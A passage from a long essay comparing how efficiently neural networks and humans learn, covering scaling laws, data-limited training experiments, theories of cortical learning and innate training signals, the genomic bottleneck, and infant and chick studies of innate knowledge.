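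A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would save less than that. Under the corrected law, going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would cut the data needed by a factor of about four. Patel rounds the limit to ten and concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

The calculation assumes a model that starts with the best balance of size and data. Enlarging a small model trained on far more text than that could save much more data, because a larger model would not have needed all that text. But Patel's figures allow little of this extra saving, because 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion parameters is 20 tokens per parameter, about what the corrected law recommends.

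### Does the law apply to brains?

The law holds fairly well within the range researchers have tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice about balancing model size and data. But the original runs had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, while a brain with 100 trillion synapses that learns from 200 million words has 500,000 synapses for every word, if a synapse can be treated as a parameter at all. The runs that Besiroglu and colleagues could not fit were the five with the fewest tokens per parameter, so the law seems least reliable when data is scarce relative to size, as it is for the brain.

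The law also assumes that size and data affect the loss separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that the two interact. The standard law was wrong by several percent for models with a great deal of one and little of the other. They got a better fit by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k, which came out between 0.31 and 0.45:

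Loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This doesn't change the derivation, because keeping the loss constant still means keeping the sum inside the brackets constant. But the fitted exponents are different. They give a maximum saving of a factor of about 7.7 for one set of runs and only about 2.7 for the other. Fitting the standard law to the first set gives about 14. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, but all of these estimates are far below 50,000.

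A more serious problem is that the law describes next-token loss. Readers of Dwarkesh Patel's essay pointed out that people would do far worse than language models on this measure. Gwern thinks that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, beats people at predicting the next token, yet people are much better at nearly everything else. People seem to gain their skills while remaining poor at predicting most words, without reaching a frontier model's loss on 200 million words. Patel's calculation holds the loss fixed, so it addresses a slightly different question from the one we care about. One reader added that a small drop in loss could greatly improve how well a model learns from a few examples.

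This objection weakens the conclusion that people are on a different curve, since we don't know where people would be on this one. It also means we can't use the Chinchilla law to rule out the idea that size alone would close the gap, but it isn't evidence for that idea.

### Training on a childhood's worth of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained models on 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a person, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach if computation were unlimited.

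With standard methods, making the network larger soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it overfitted. The best loss was 3.75, close to the 3.73 that the corrected Chinchilla law gives for 200 million tokens and unlimited parameters. The close match is partly luck, because the law was fitted to different text.

The team then increased weight decay to about 30 times its usual strength. Larger models now did better than smaller ones at every size tested, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large network. Combining the predictions of several separately trained networks (an ensemble) lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. The best ensemble the team actually trained had five networks, and the standard method would need 3.75 times as much data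 to match it.

These simple changes bring large gains. Multiplying the fivefold saving by the sevenfold saving from unlimited size gives about 37, which still leaves a factor of more than 1,000 between machines and people. Kim and colleagues also estimated how quickly each method improves with more data and found almost the same rates, so their changes seem to shift the learning curve without making it steeper.

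Xu and colleagues also studied repeated training on scarce text and found that a law in which network size and the amount of data interact fits such runs better than the alternatives. This is another reason not to trust the standard law's figure for very large networks with little data.

Getting more from the same text also takes time. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) varied the batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each change to its weights. When training reused a billion tokens, batches of 64 sequences worked best, compared with 512 or more in typical training. Small batches make the changes noisier, which probably discourages memorising. With small batches, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could benefit from 20 passes through the text instead of 8, and from 32 after further adjustments.

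But each change to the weights can start only after the previous one is finished, so adding chips speeds up training much less with small batches than with large ones. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model close to its best on 10 trillion tokens could take over 20 years, and a company with plenty of text has little reason to wait that long.

### Gwern's proposal

Gwern suspects that the missing ingredient is a training method that would work only in networks far larger than today's. The idea comes from an odd result called grokking. A small network trained on simple arithmetic quickly memorises its examples but fails on new ones. If training continues long after that, the network sometimes starts to get new ones right too.

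Gwern explains this by how many settings of the weights produce each solution. Few settings produce a memorised table, because it needs precise weights, while many more produce a general method for adding, which is simpler. Weight decay or a similar pressure eventually pushes the network out of the narrow region where it memorises, and it drifts until it reaches the wider region where it uses the general method, and tends to stay there. On this account, today's language models settle into the first good solution that training reaches, a huge collection of memorised facts and shortcuts.

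Gwern proposes a remedy called "catapulting", in which the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent, repeatedly rises and falls. High rates throw the network out of its current solution, and low rates let it settle into a new one. The network would have over 10 trillion parameters, possibly over 100 trillion, but would train on only about 100 million words, as varied as possible so that memorising them would help little. It would remember little of this text and appear to be failing for most of its training. Gwern expects it to eventually generalise as people do and ignore the tiny changes to images that fool today's networks. He also thinks catapulting would explain why children develop in spurts and forget their early years.

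Nobody has trained a network like this, but Gwern suggests a cheap test with small networks and arithmetic:

1. Train networks with the usual learning rates and with many different rising and falling schedules.
2. Test them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, such as sums with more digits than any in training.
3. Compare how fast the errors fall as training grows, and ignore how many errors each network makes at the start.
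4. Look inside the most promising networks to check whether they have learned a real method for arithmetic.

The rate of improvement matters more than the starting point because a faster learner eventually overtakes a slower one. Suppose each doubling of training cuts one network's errors by 20% and another's by 30%. If the second starts with twice as many errors, it makes fewer after six doublings. A similar test with images would show whether a catapulted network is harder to fool.

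In *q0*, the nearest experiment so far, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, using strong weight decay and a learning rate that rose and fell every two passes through the text. They saved a copy at the end of each cycle, and after the first few cycles each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. The combined predictions of 128 copies, after 256 passes in total, matched an ordinary model trained on about 12 times as much data. A longer run of 960 passes raised that multiple to 12.9.

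That is weaker support for Gwern than it sounds, because a plain ensemble of eight separately trained networks had already reached about ten times with the same number of passes. The rising and falling rates and the other changes together added only a little. The gain also came from combining many networks, whereas Gwern predicts that a single one will suddenly generalise. On the other hand, Mandal and colleagues mainly measured ordinary loss, which Gwern expects to be misleading, and their networks were thousands of times smaller than the ones he has in mind.

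The proposal would be easier to judge if Gwern had said how long to train before giving up. A failure can always be blamed on a run that was too short, too small or on the wrong schedule. The arithmetic test avoids some of this, because small networks need so little compute that they can be trained for a very long time on many schedules. If errors on hard problems fell no faster under any of those schedules, there would be little reason to spend a lot of money on the full version.

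### Is an ingredient missing?

Others think that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. They argue that a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already had some 16 years of general training, and should be compared with a network that has had the same. People get much slower at a video game when an experimenter redraws it to hide familiar cues such as ladders and keys, so prior learning clearly matters. They attribute the rest of the gap to people's very large brains, biases and rewards from evolution, and ability to plan with a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions.

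Machines may also use more data partly because text has been so cheap that companies have had little reason to use it sparingly. They could have used less, since training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text.

Self-driving cars are the main test case. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has roughly 3,000 times as many synapses. If something like the Chinchilla law holds for driving, a network this small needs enormous amounts of data to make up for its size.

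Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. In his fairer test, any known general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours of driving. He is confident that it would not drive as well as a person. If this worked, he argues, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

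The reply is that the network would be too big to fit in a car and learning this way would take a lot of computation. One defender of this view thinks there is a 60% chance that an existing planning algorithm, greatly scaled up, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

I think Byrnes has the better argument about what to measure, because his test gives both learners the same experience.

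A network too big for a car's computer could still be tested in a simulator, so that limit doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated this, though the cost might. Until somebody runs the test, the lack of a demonstration is only moderate evidence that an ingredient is missing.

They also disagree about whether imagination explains why people need so little data. A learner with a world model can practise on imagined experience, and programs that do so have matched people at many Atari games after two hours of play. Byrnes doubts that this explains human efficiency, because someone who replays a memory or imagines a chess game is paying little attention to the world, and so loses time for new experience. A teenager can't fit thousands of imagined hours into a few weeks of lessons. This argument would fail if the brain could rehearse unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes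 finds that implausible.

Both sides accept that today's language models lack something people have. Defenders of current methods expect it to resemble existing algorithms and to need more computation. Byrnes expects it to be a kind of learning that nobody has found yet, and guesses that this learning could reach human level on a single gaming chip.

### Learning from a prompt

The comparison is fairer when both learners can use what they already know. A trained language model can learn from examples or instructions in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example, and it can write working code for a new software library after reading the documentation once. In-context learning resembles an educated adult reading a manual much more closely than training from random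 weights does.

By this standard, the gap looks much smaller. Gwern mentions an experiment in which a model learned to work with an unknown language from a book, and one of Patel's readers suggested that models may need less material than people to learn a language this way. But the comparison favors the model, which can read a whole grammar at once and refer back to any page, while a person would forget most of it. Looking something up is easier than learning it.

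A model also loses what it learns from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. But according to Patel, the standard training method has a model attempt each practice problem hundreds to thousands of times, while a student might attempt it once or twice.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same trouble with new ideas. Today's models understand the transformer well because they have read millions of articles, answers and programs that discuss or use it. If an AI system invented something equally important, the next model would not learn it nearly as well from a single write-up in its training data. Developers would first have to produce many varied examples. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, and lists better in-context learning among the remedies.

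These observations are compatible if prompts work best for new combinations of familiar ideas. A new software library mostly rearranges concepts that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, but a new branch of mathematics may not. To test this, researchers could give a model and a graduate student the same textbook on a subject invented after the model's training, then give both problems that the book doesn't solve. Testing them again a month later, without the book, would show how much each had retained.

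For many jobs, the gap may not matter much. Patel points out that a company has to teach a model a skill only once and can then spread the cost over billions of uses, so even very wasteful training can pay for itself. The gap matters most for work that keeps changing before anyone can collect enough examples.

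## Does the brain follow such a recipe?

The human brain is the best example we have of a system that learns a lot from little data. If the simple-recipe claim is right, most of the brain should be a general learning system that starts with little knowledge. The argument is mainly about the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which adults use for seeing, speaking and planning.

### One design for many jobs

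Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm. Most of the cortex has six layers of cells, whether it processes sounds or grammar. Byrnes defends the hypothesis in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), though he accepts that areas differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their cells and their long-range connections. By one count, the human cortex has 180 distinguishable areas. Byrnes thinks each area runs a copy of one algorithm with its own settings, wiring and loss function.

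One of his reasons is that the differences are gradual. Some older parts of the cortex, such as the hippocampus, have only three layers, and areas with intermediate forms lie between them and the six-layered parts. A neural network can lose a few units at a time and still be able to learn at every step, whereas a program that sorts lists can't change gradually into one that solves logic puzzles while remaining useful throughout.

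If every brain area runs the same algorithm, the areas must come to do different things mainly because they receive different inputs and training signals. The same is true of transformers, which can learn to produce text, pictures or robot movements.

The human brain's abilities also seem to come more from its size than from a new design. Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei that remain. In *The Remarkable, Yet Not Extraordinary, Human Brain as a Scaled-Up Primate Brain* (2012), she reports that people have about 86 billion neurons, roughly what the trend in other primates predicts for a brain of our size. Rodents follow a different trend. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

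Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, similarly argue that the human cortex grew because the cells that produce its neurons multiplied more, which made more copies of the same structure. This fits the simple-recipe claim, but human evolution could also have changed wiring or reward signals, and counting neurons wouldn't detect those changes.

The most famous evidence for a general learner comes from experiments on newborn ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how researchers damaged a part of the midbrain where fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

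When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex had patches of cells that responded to edges at particular angles, as the visual cortex does. The connections within the auditory cortex had also come to resemble those in the visual cortex, although the surgeons had not touched it. In a later experiment, ferrets with one rewired hemisphere learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the ordinary visual pathway on that side hardly affected their responses to light, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex abolished them.

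### How much can an area change?

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that researchers have read too much into such results. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input and performs a new computation on it, and the animal's behaviour depends on both. The ferrets' behaviour depended on the rewired cortex, but the task only required them to tell light from sound, and nobody showed that they used the cells that responded to edges.

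Makin and Krakauer prefer an explanation that the original researchers also proposed, which is that the auditory and visual areas may already perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. This counts against the idea that experience can give an area any job, but it is close to what cortical uniformity predicts. The two views would predict different results for an area with a less similar structure. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would develop the same patches if it received signals from the eyes.

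Brain damage around birth provides another test. If any healthy area could take over any job, infants who have strokes should recover well, but most have lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception, since some children who lose language areas on the left side of the brain develop normal language using the matching areas on the right. Scans show that these areas are active during language in healthy people too, so the children are strengthening an existing ability. Byrnes is more encouraged by the infants who do recover fully, because they show that some of the brain's detailed structure isn't necessary for intelligence. The poor recovery of most infants is compatible with this view, since a stroke may destroy connections that a general learner would need to receive its data.

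Adult brains seem to change even less. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor et al., 2025) reports brain scans of three people, taken before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. A classifier trained on the pre-amputation scans to recognise finger movements could still tell which missing finger a person was trying to move, with 67% to 90% accuracy at the last scans. The brain area for the lips did not spread into the area for the missing hand, although earlier studies had suggested it would.

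This is strong evidence against a dramatic takeover in these three adults, but it shows little about how the map formed, because a network can learn from scratch and then keep its weights largely unchanged. The hand area also still had some input, since the participants could try to move their missing fingers.

Specialised areas also lie in similar places in different people. Experience could still create them, because copies of one algorithm with similar wiring and similar experience would develop in similar ways. For example, literate adults have an area that responds to written words in roughly the same place, although writing is far too recent for evolution to have built an area for it. Knowledge of writing therefore can't be inborn, though inborn connections to vision and language may make that location suitable.

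Studying blind people helps separate the effects of wiring from those of visual experience. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that many visual areas keep their usual specialities without sight. An area that normally responds to visual motion responds to moving sounds and touches. One that normally responds to the sight of faces responds when people born blind feel a face. Even in people born without eyes, the connections between early visual areas preserve the layout of the visual field. This part of the wiring can't depend on signals from the eyes, so it is good evidence for an innate prior in the architecture.

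In people born blind, the visual cortex also takes on work that seems unrelated to vision. It responds more strongly to complex sentences than to simple ones, and more strongly to harder mathematical problems. Blind people with stronger responses do better on tests of grammar. Makin and Krakauer suspect that blindness only strengthens inputs that sighted people also have. Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's strict definition of reorganisation but doubt that stronger inputs alone can explain responses that depend on grammar or difficulty. The correlation with test scores doesn't prove that the visual cortex processes grammar, but these findings are the best human evidence that experience can change what an area does as well as which sense it serves.

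### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex), and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. He proposes that it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Evolution has hardwired most of it, and it produces reflexes, drives and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

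A system that learns from scratch can still have a lot built in. The genome would supply its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. In machine-learning terms, Byrnes claims that the cortex starts with an architecture and a learning rule but without useful weights. The inborn wiring in blind people is consistent with this claim, because wiring can favour some kinds of learning without containing any skill.

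The two subsystems need separate sensory processing. A mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Evolution couldn't have attached the escape circuit to a bird detector in the visual cortex, because learning determines which cortical neurons, if any, come to represent birds.

Byrnes's most specific evidence concerns tiny neurons called granule cells. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain. They mix their inputs in many different combinations, and Byrnes thinks the fine details of the mixing are random. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure. If the mixing is random, genes can't specify which combination will be useful to the next cell, so that cell has to learn it. This argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the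 cortex, where only some areas have a layer of granule cells.

Byrnes himself relies more on how many facts about the brain he has been able to explain with his hypothesis. That is less persuasive to anyone else, because a flexible theory can fit many facts after they are known. But his hypothesis would be at least partly wrong if the cortex controlled some useful behaviour that the animal had never had a chance to learn.

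### From a moving blob to the word "spider"

If the steering subsystem contains only fixed circuits, it can't know what a spider is. But people feel uneasy when someone merely mentions that there is a spider behind them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes explains how a learned predictor could connect an inborn reaction to a learned concept:

1. A circuit in the brainstem detects a simple visual pattern, such as something small and dark that scuttles. It also reacts to centipedes, and it may miss a venomous spider that sits still.
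2. The circuit triggers a flinch and a feeling of alarm. It also turns the person's eyes and attention towards the thing that moved.
3. The cortex has already learned a concept of spiders from experience, and the neurons that represent it become active. Without the shift of attention, the person might still be daydreaming about a holiday, and the brain would link the alarm to the holiday.
4. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the alarm. Whenever the prediction is wrong, its connections change to reduce the error.
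5. Later, the word "spider" activates the same concept in the cortex. The predictor responds, and its output can set off the alarm even though there is nothing to see.

Suppose the first spider was in a basement. The predictor may at first connect the alarm to basements as well as spiders. On later basement visits without a spider, it predicts an alarm that doesn't come, and the connection from "basement" weakens. The connection from "spider" remains because it keeps predicting the alarm correctly.

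Evolution only has to supply the detector, the reaction and a predictor with access to the cortex; it doesn't have to specify which neurons will represent spiders. The same arrangement could connect an inborn reaction to something that didn't exist when the reaction evolved. Marblestone told Patel that it might explain why he would be embarrassed if he described a famous scientist's theory badly on a podcast.

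Laughter may work in a similar way. Byrnes proposes that an inborn circuit makes a baby laugh when there are mild signs of danger but the baby is otherwise safe, as in tickling. A predictor then learns which other situations have the same mixture, eventually including jokes. Researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats, according to Asterisk.

Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors, somewhat less confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about particular social instincts. The learning step is plausible because it is ordinary supervised learning, with the alarm as the label. But evidence for the separate parts doesn't establish that the brain connects them this way.

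### Did evolution mainly supply training signals?

Marblestone builds on this division to argue that evolution's main contribution was a large set of specific training signals. Squirrels and people have cortices with much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another. He thinks this is largely because their steering subsystems reward and draw attention to different things. The signals also change as an animal develops, so they could act as a curriculum.

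His first piece of evidence is where the brain's different cell types are found. In 2004, one neuroscientist estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 types. Atlases of the whole mouse brain, published in 2023, instead showed the greatest variety in deeper regions, including the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Chen and Macosko report that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types. As these regions get larger, their number of cell types grows more slowly than their number of neurons, while in the steering regions it grows faster.

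We would expect this if the steering subsystem contains many separate inborn circuits, but those circuits need not produce training signals. Chen and Macosko's example is swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to act in sequence without letting food into the airway. A brainstem could need hundreds of cell types for jobs like this and still send only a few signals to the cortex. The atlases provide separate evidence about the cells but don't show what the cells are for. Chen and Macosko's interpretation isn't independent support for the theory, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring it and thank both him and Marblestone for discussions.

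Experiments that activate particular cells provide more direct evidence. In rodents, stimulating different groups of cells can produce thirst, itching or nausea, or make an animal behave as if it had been isolated. These states can make an animal seek or avoid things, so they could plausibly train it.

Fruit flies also seem to have many training signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. If the whole centre learned from one overall reward, the fly would have no obvious need for so many kinds.

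Songbirds show that a training signal can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, so the song stays as it is. Evolution supplied a tendency to copy, but it can't have specified the whole objective in advance, because the bird learns its target song from experience.

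These examples are strong evidence that animals have several training signals, some of them elaborate, but they don't show that such signals explain human intelligence. Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details" in Asterisk, and he called it "very speculative" when speaking to Patel. He thinks testing it would require large brain-mapping projects. Nobody has yet shown that a network trained with a realistic set of evolved signals learns as efficiently as a person.

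They also may not be the main reason humans learn so efficiently. An inborn reward can make a child want to learn from adults, but it can't contain knowledge of driving or algebra. Marblestone could reply that social signals help indirectly. In one computer model he cites, an inborn detector for things that set other things moving trains a system to recognise hands. The system then learns where people are looking by assuming that they usually look at hands, and following someone's gaze makes it easier to imitate them. Even with the better data this would provide, a child would still have to learn a lot from each example. Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone draws on, attributes the efficiency gap mainly to the brain's learning algorithm.

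### What can a genome hold?

Both proposals have to fit into the genome, as would any inborn knowledge. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each holds two bits because it can take four forms. The genome's capacity is therefore at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where every synapse leads would take 3,600 trillion bits, about 580,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would be 16,000 times too many.

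The genome therefore can't list the brain's connections one by one, but it could contain rules that generate them. Similarly, the convolutional layer described earlier needs only 280 numbers, while a fully connected layer of the same size has over 31 million. The genome's limited capacity matters much less for small brains. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Listing the neuron each synapse leads to would take fewer than 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

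Anthony Zador (2019) calls this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning*. He argues that animals depend much less on clever learning algorithms than AI researchers tend to assume. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Zador concludes that evolution has produced much of what training produces in an artificial network, and that the genome passes this on as compact rules for wiring a brain. Those rules also let animals learn quickly.

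Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single system. A colt's first steps show that part of its nervous system is ready at birth, but that part could be the brainstem and spinal cord. The example would be evidence against the idea that the cortex learns from scratch only if the cortex controlled those steps.

In *Encoding Innate Ability through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a bottleneck can preserve a skill. They used a small network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. Each unit in the larger network has a label. The small network takes the labels of any two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

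Suppose the larger network has a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and so a million weights. Ten-bit labels can distinguish 1,000 units, so the small network needs 20 inputs for a pair of labels. With 50 units in its middle layer and one output, it has 1,101 parameters, about one for every 900 weights it generates. It can't store a million unrelated numbers, so it has to generate weights that follow patterns. If the labels indicate position, for example, it could learn to connect units that are close together.

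Shuvaev and colleagues found that they could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude in this way. The resulting networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before they had any training of their own. On harder problems, the compressed wiring also helped them learn new tasks. The bottleneck seems to have kept general features of the wiring and discarded details that mattered only for the original task.

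So a small genome could still produce a brain with inborn skills. But the experiment relied on experience, because the compressed rules came from optimising networks on a task. In animals, the equivalent of that optimisation is the success or failure of millions of generations of ancestors.

The result also doesn't show which parts of a real brain were set up this way by evolution. If the cortex is one of them, some of its outputs should be useful before it has had any experience to learn from. Byrnes's hypothesis rules this out. Testing this in newborn babies is difficult because their cortex may have started learning in the womb, and their behavior could come from the brainstem.

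## Must some knowledge be built in?

Newborn babies can't search for a hidden toy, so since the 1960s psychologists have measured how long babies look at different events to work out what they expect of the world. Some expectations appear so early that many researchers think they come from evolution. Engineers have trained neural networks that start without any such knowledge to see whether they acquire it.

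This research bears on three questions that people often mix up: whether humans have innate knowledge, whether a machine without that knowledge can learn the same things, and whether it can do so from as little data as a child gets. Foals can walk within hours of birth, but a robot can still learn to walk. Similarly, innate knowledge in babies would not refute the simple-recipe claim, though it could help explain why people need so little data.

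### What infants expect

Nativism is the view that important parts of human knowledge are innate. Its leading modern version is the theory of core knowledge. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) named four innate systems, for objects, agents (things that act towards goals), number and geometry. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) adds places and social beings. On this theory, children learn quickly because they already have a few abstract ideas about what they are learning, for example that objects are solid and move along continuous paths. The systems work automatically and unconsciously, and adults still use them.

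Most of the evidence comes from a method called violation of expectation. An experimenter shows an infant a possible event and an impossible one, and measures how long the infant looks at each. Renée Baillargeon placed an object behind a panel that swung like a drawbridge. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* recounts that infants as young as three and a half months looked longer when the panel seemed to pass through the object, apparently because they expected the object to still be there.

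Infants' mistakes are also evidence about what is built in. In an experiment Spelke describes, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. If the two visible ends moved together, the infants took them to be one rod. If the rod stayed still, they had no expectation either way, although an adult would see one rod. In another experiment, a toy duck and a shoe took turns coming out from behind a screen. Ten-month-olds were no more surprised to find one object behind the screen than two, even though they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. Infants seem to keep track of objects by where they go rather than by what they are. A general ability to notice patterns would not obviously fail in this way.

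Evidence for a sense of number starts even earlier. Newborns who hear sequences of 4 or 12 syllables look longer at pictures with the matching number of objects, but they can't yet tell 4 from 8. By six months, when infants see ten objects go behind a screen and five come out, they look longer if the screen then rises to reveal ten.

The evidence for places comes from toddlers who lost their bearings in a rectangular room. They searched for a hidden toy using the shape of the room and ignored a brightly coloured wall, just as rats do. Infants also seem to understand agents. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, six-month-olds watched a hand reach for one of two toys, and then the toys swapped places. They looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the same one.

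### How much can looking times prove?

An infant might look longer at an event just because it is new or eye-catching. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures* (2016), Dunn and Bremner compared how six-month-olds reacted to a new object and to one the experimenters had secretly switched. Looking time increased in both cases, so it could not distinguish novelty from a broken expectation. Social looking did differ between the two, which suggests that the infants had expectations but that looking time, the usual measure, is a poor way to detect them.

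On other measures, infants show knowledge of hidden objects later. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* reports that infants' pupil sizes showed expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10. Nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it somewhere else. Their knowledge may be too weak to guide their search, or they may know less than the drawbridge experiment suggests.

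Even a perfect looking-time experiment at three and a half months would show only that the knowledge comes early, because by then an infant has been awake for something like 1,000 hours. In *Modeling infant object perception as program induction* (2023), Fränken, Lucas and colleagues report that a general-purpose learning system learned from a small number of examples that objects are rigid and persist, in eight simple worlds based on infant experiments. If a few examples are enough for infants too, they could learn this within weeks. Ruling that out would require controlling everything a newborn sees, which experimenters can do with chicks but not with babies.

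### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers whose walls displayed a virtual room. The room contained a single virtual object, and the chicks became attached to it as they would to their mother. In the first experiment, the object was never hidden during the first four days. Then it moved behind one of two screens, and all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding it.

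In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, without crossing the space between them. The chicks saw this thousands of times and never saw the object behave normally. All four still went to the screen where the object had disappeared, as did the four chicks raised in a normal world. A learner that only picked up patterns should have learned to go to the opposite screen, because this world was as predictable as a normal one.

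The groups were small, but every chick behaved the same way, which is very good evidence for an innate prior in chicks. Experience still matters, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump around develop a weaker grasp of object permanence. The result also may not hold for people, because a chick has to follow its mother soon after hatching, while a human baby has months to learn before it can crawl.

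### Innate without being a list of facts

The best-known reply to nativism is *Rethinking Innateness*, a 1996 book by Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and colleagues. In their account, evolution could fix the strengths of individual connections, so that the brain contains knowledge from the start, as a trained network does. It could instead fix the architecture, or the timing of development, such as when an area starts and stops learning. They argue that detailed innate connection strengths are rare in the cortex, and cite experiments like the one on rewired ferrets. Architecture and timing could still lead nearly all children to learn the same things.

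Elman's example of timing was a small recurrent network trained on an artificial language with nested clauses. The network failed when it had its full memory from the beginning. It succeeded when its memory was short at first and grew in stages, because the short memory limited it to simple patterns until it had learned them. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that similar networks learned such languages at least as well without this early limit on memory.

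The chicks may be a better example. Wood and colleagues point out that waves of activity cross the retina long before an animal first sees. Each wave is a bounded patch that moves along a continuous path, much like an object. A brain that links signals close together in time could learn from these waves that objects persist. If the period for learning this then ended, later evidence against it would have little effect. Wood and colleagues offer this as speculation, but it would explain the results without any gene for object permanence.

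Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested part of this idea in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*. They trained small vision transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The training objective rewarded similar representations for images within the same 300 milliseconds and different ones for images further apart. Before training, the networks had none of the organisation of a newborn visual system. Afterwards, their early layers were sensitive to the angles of lines, their later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour, and each layer drew on a larger part of the image than the one before.

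Genes help to produce the waves, so Pandey and colleagues go too far in presenting this as a test of whether such structure can develop without instructions from genes. It is more accurate to say that evolution can supply training data as well as wiring, as engineers do when they add rotated copies of molecules to a training set. A rule for making waves would take up very little of the genome's limited capacity. The experiment produced sensitivity to edges and shapes, which falls far short of expecting an object to continue to exist while it is hidden.

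Some nativists might accept most of this. In a commentary on Spelke's book, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that the theory treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops. Spelke does suggest a mechanism for knowledge of objects, which is nearly the same as the one above. Before birth, activity in older parts of the brain beneath the cortex simulates solid bodies in motion. Some findings from newborns also point to those older parts. If knowledge of objects does originate there, it could be innate even if the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes believes.

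### Raising a network like a chick

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave chicks and networks the same visual experience to test whether a general learner can do what a newborn does. For a week, each chick saw a single object turning through a range of 60 degrees. The chick then had to choose between this object, seen from a new angle, and an unfamiliar one. The chicks recognised the familiar object from all 11 new ranges of view, even though a change of angle could alter the image more than a change of object did.

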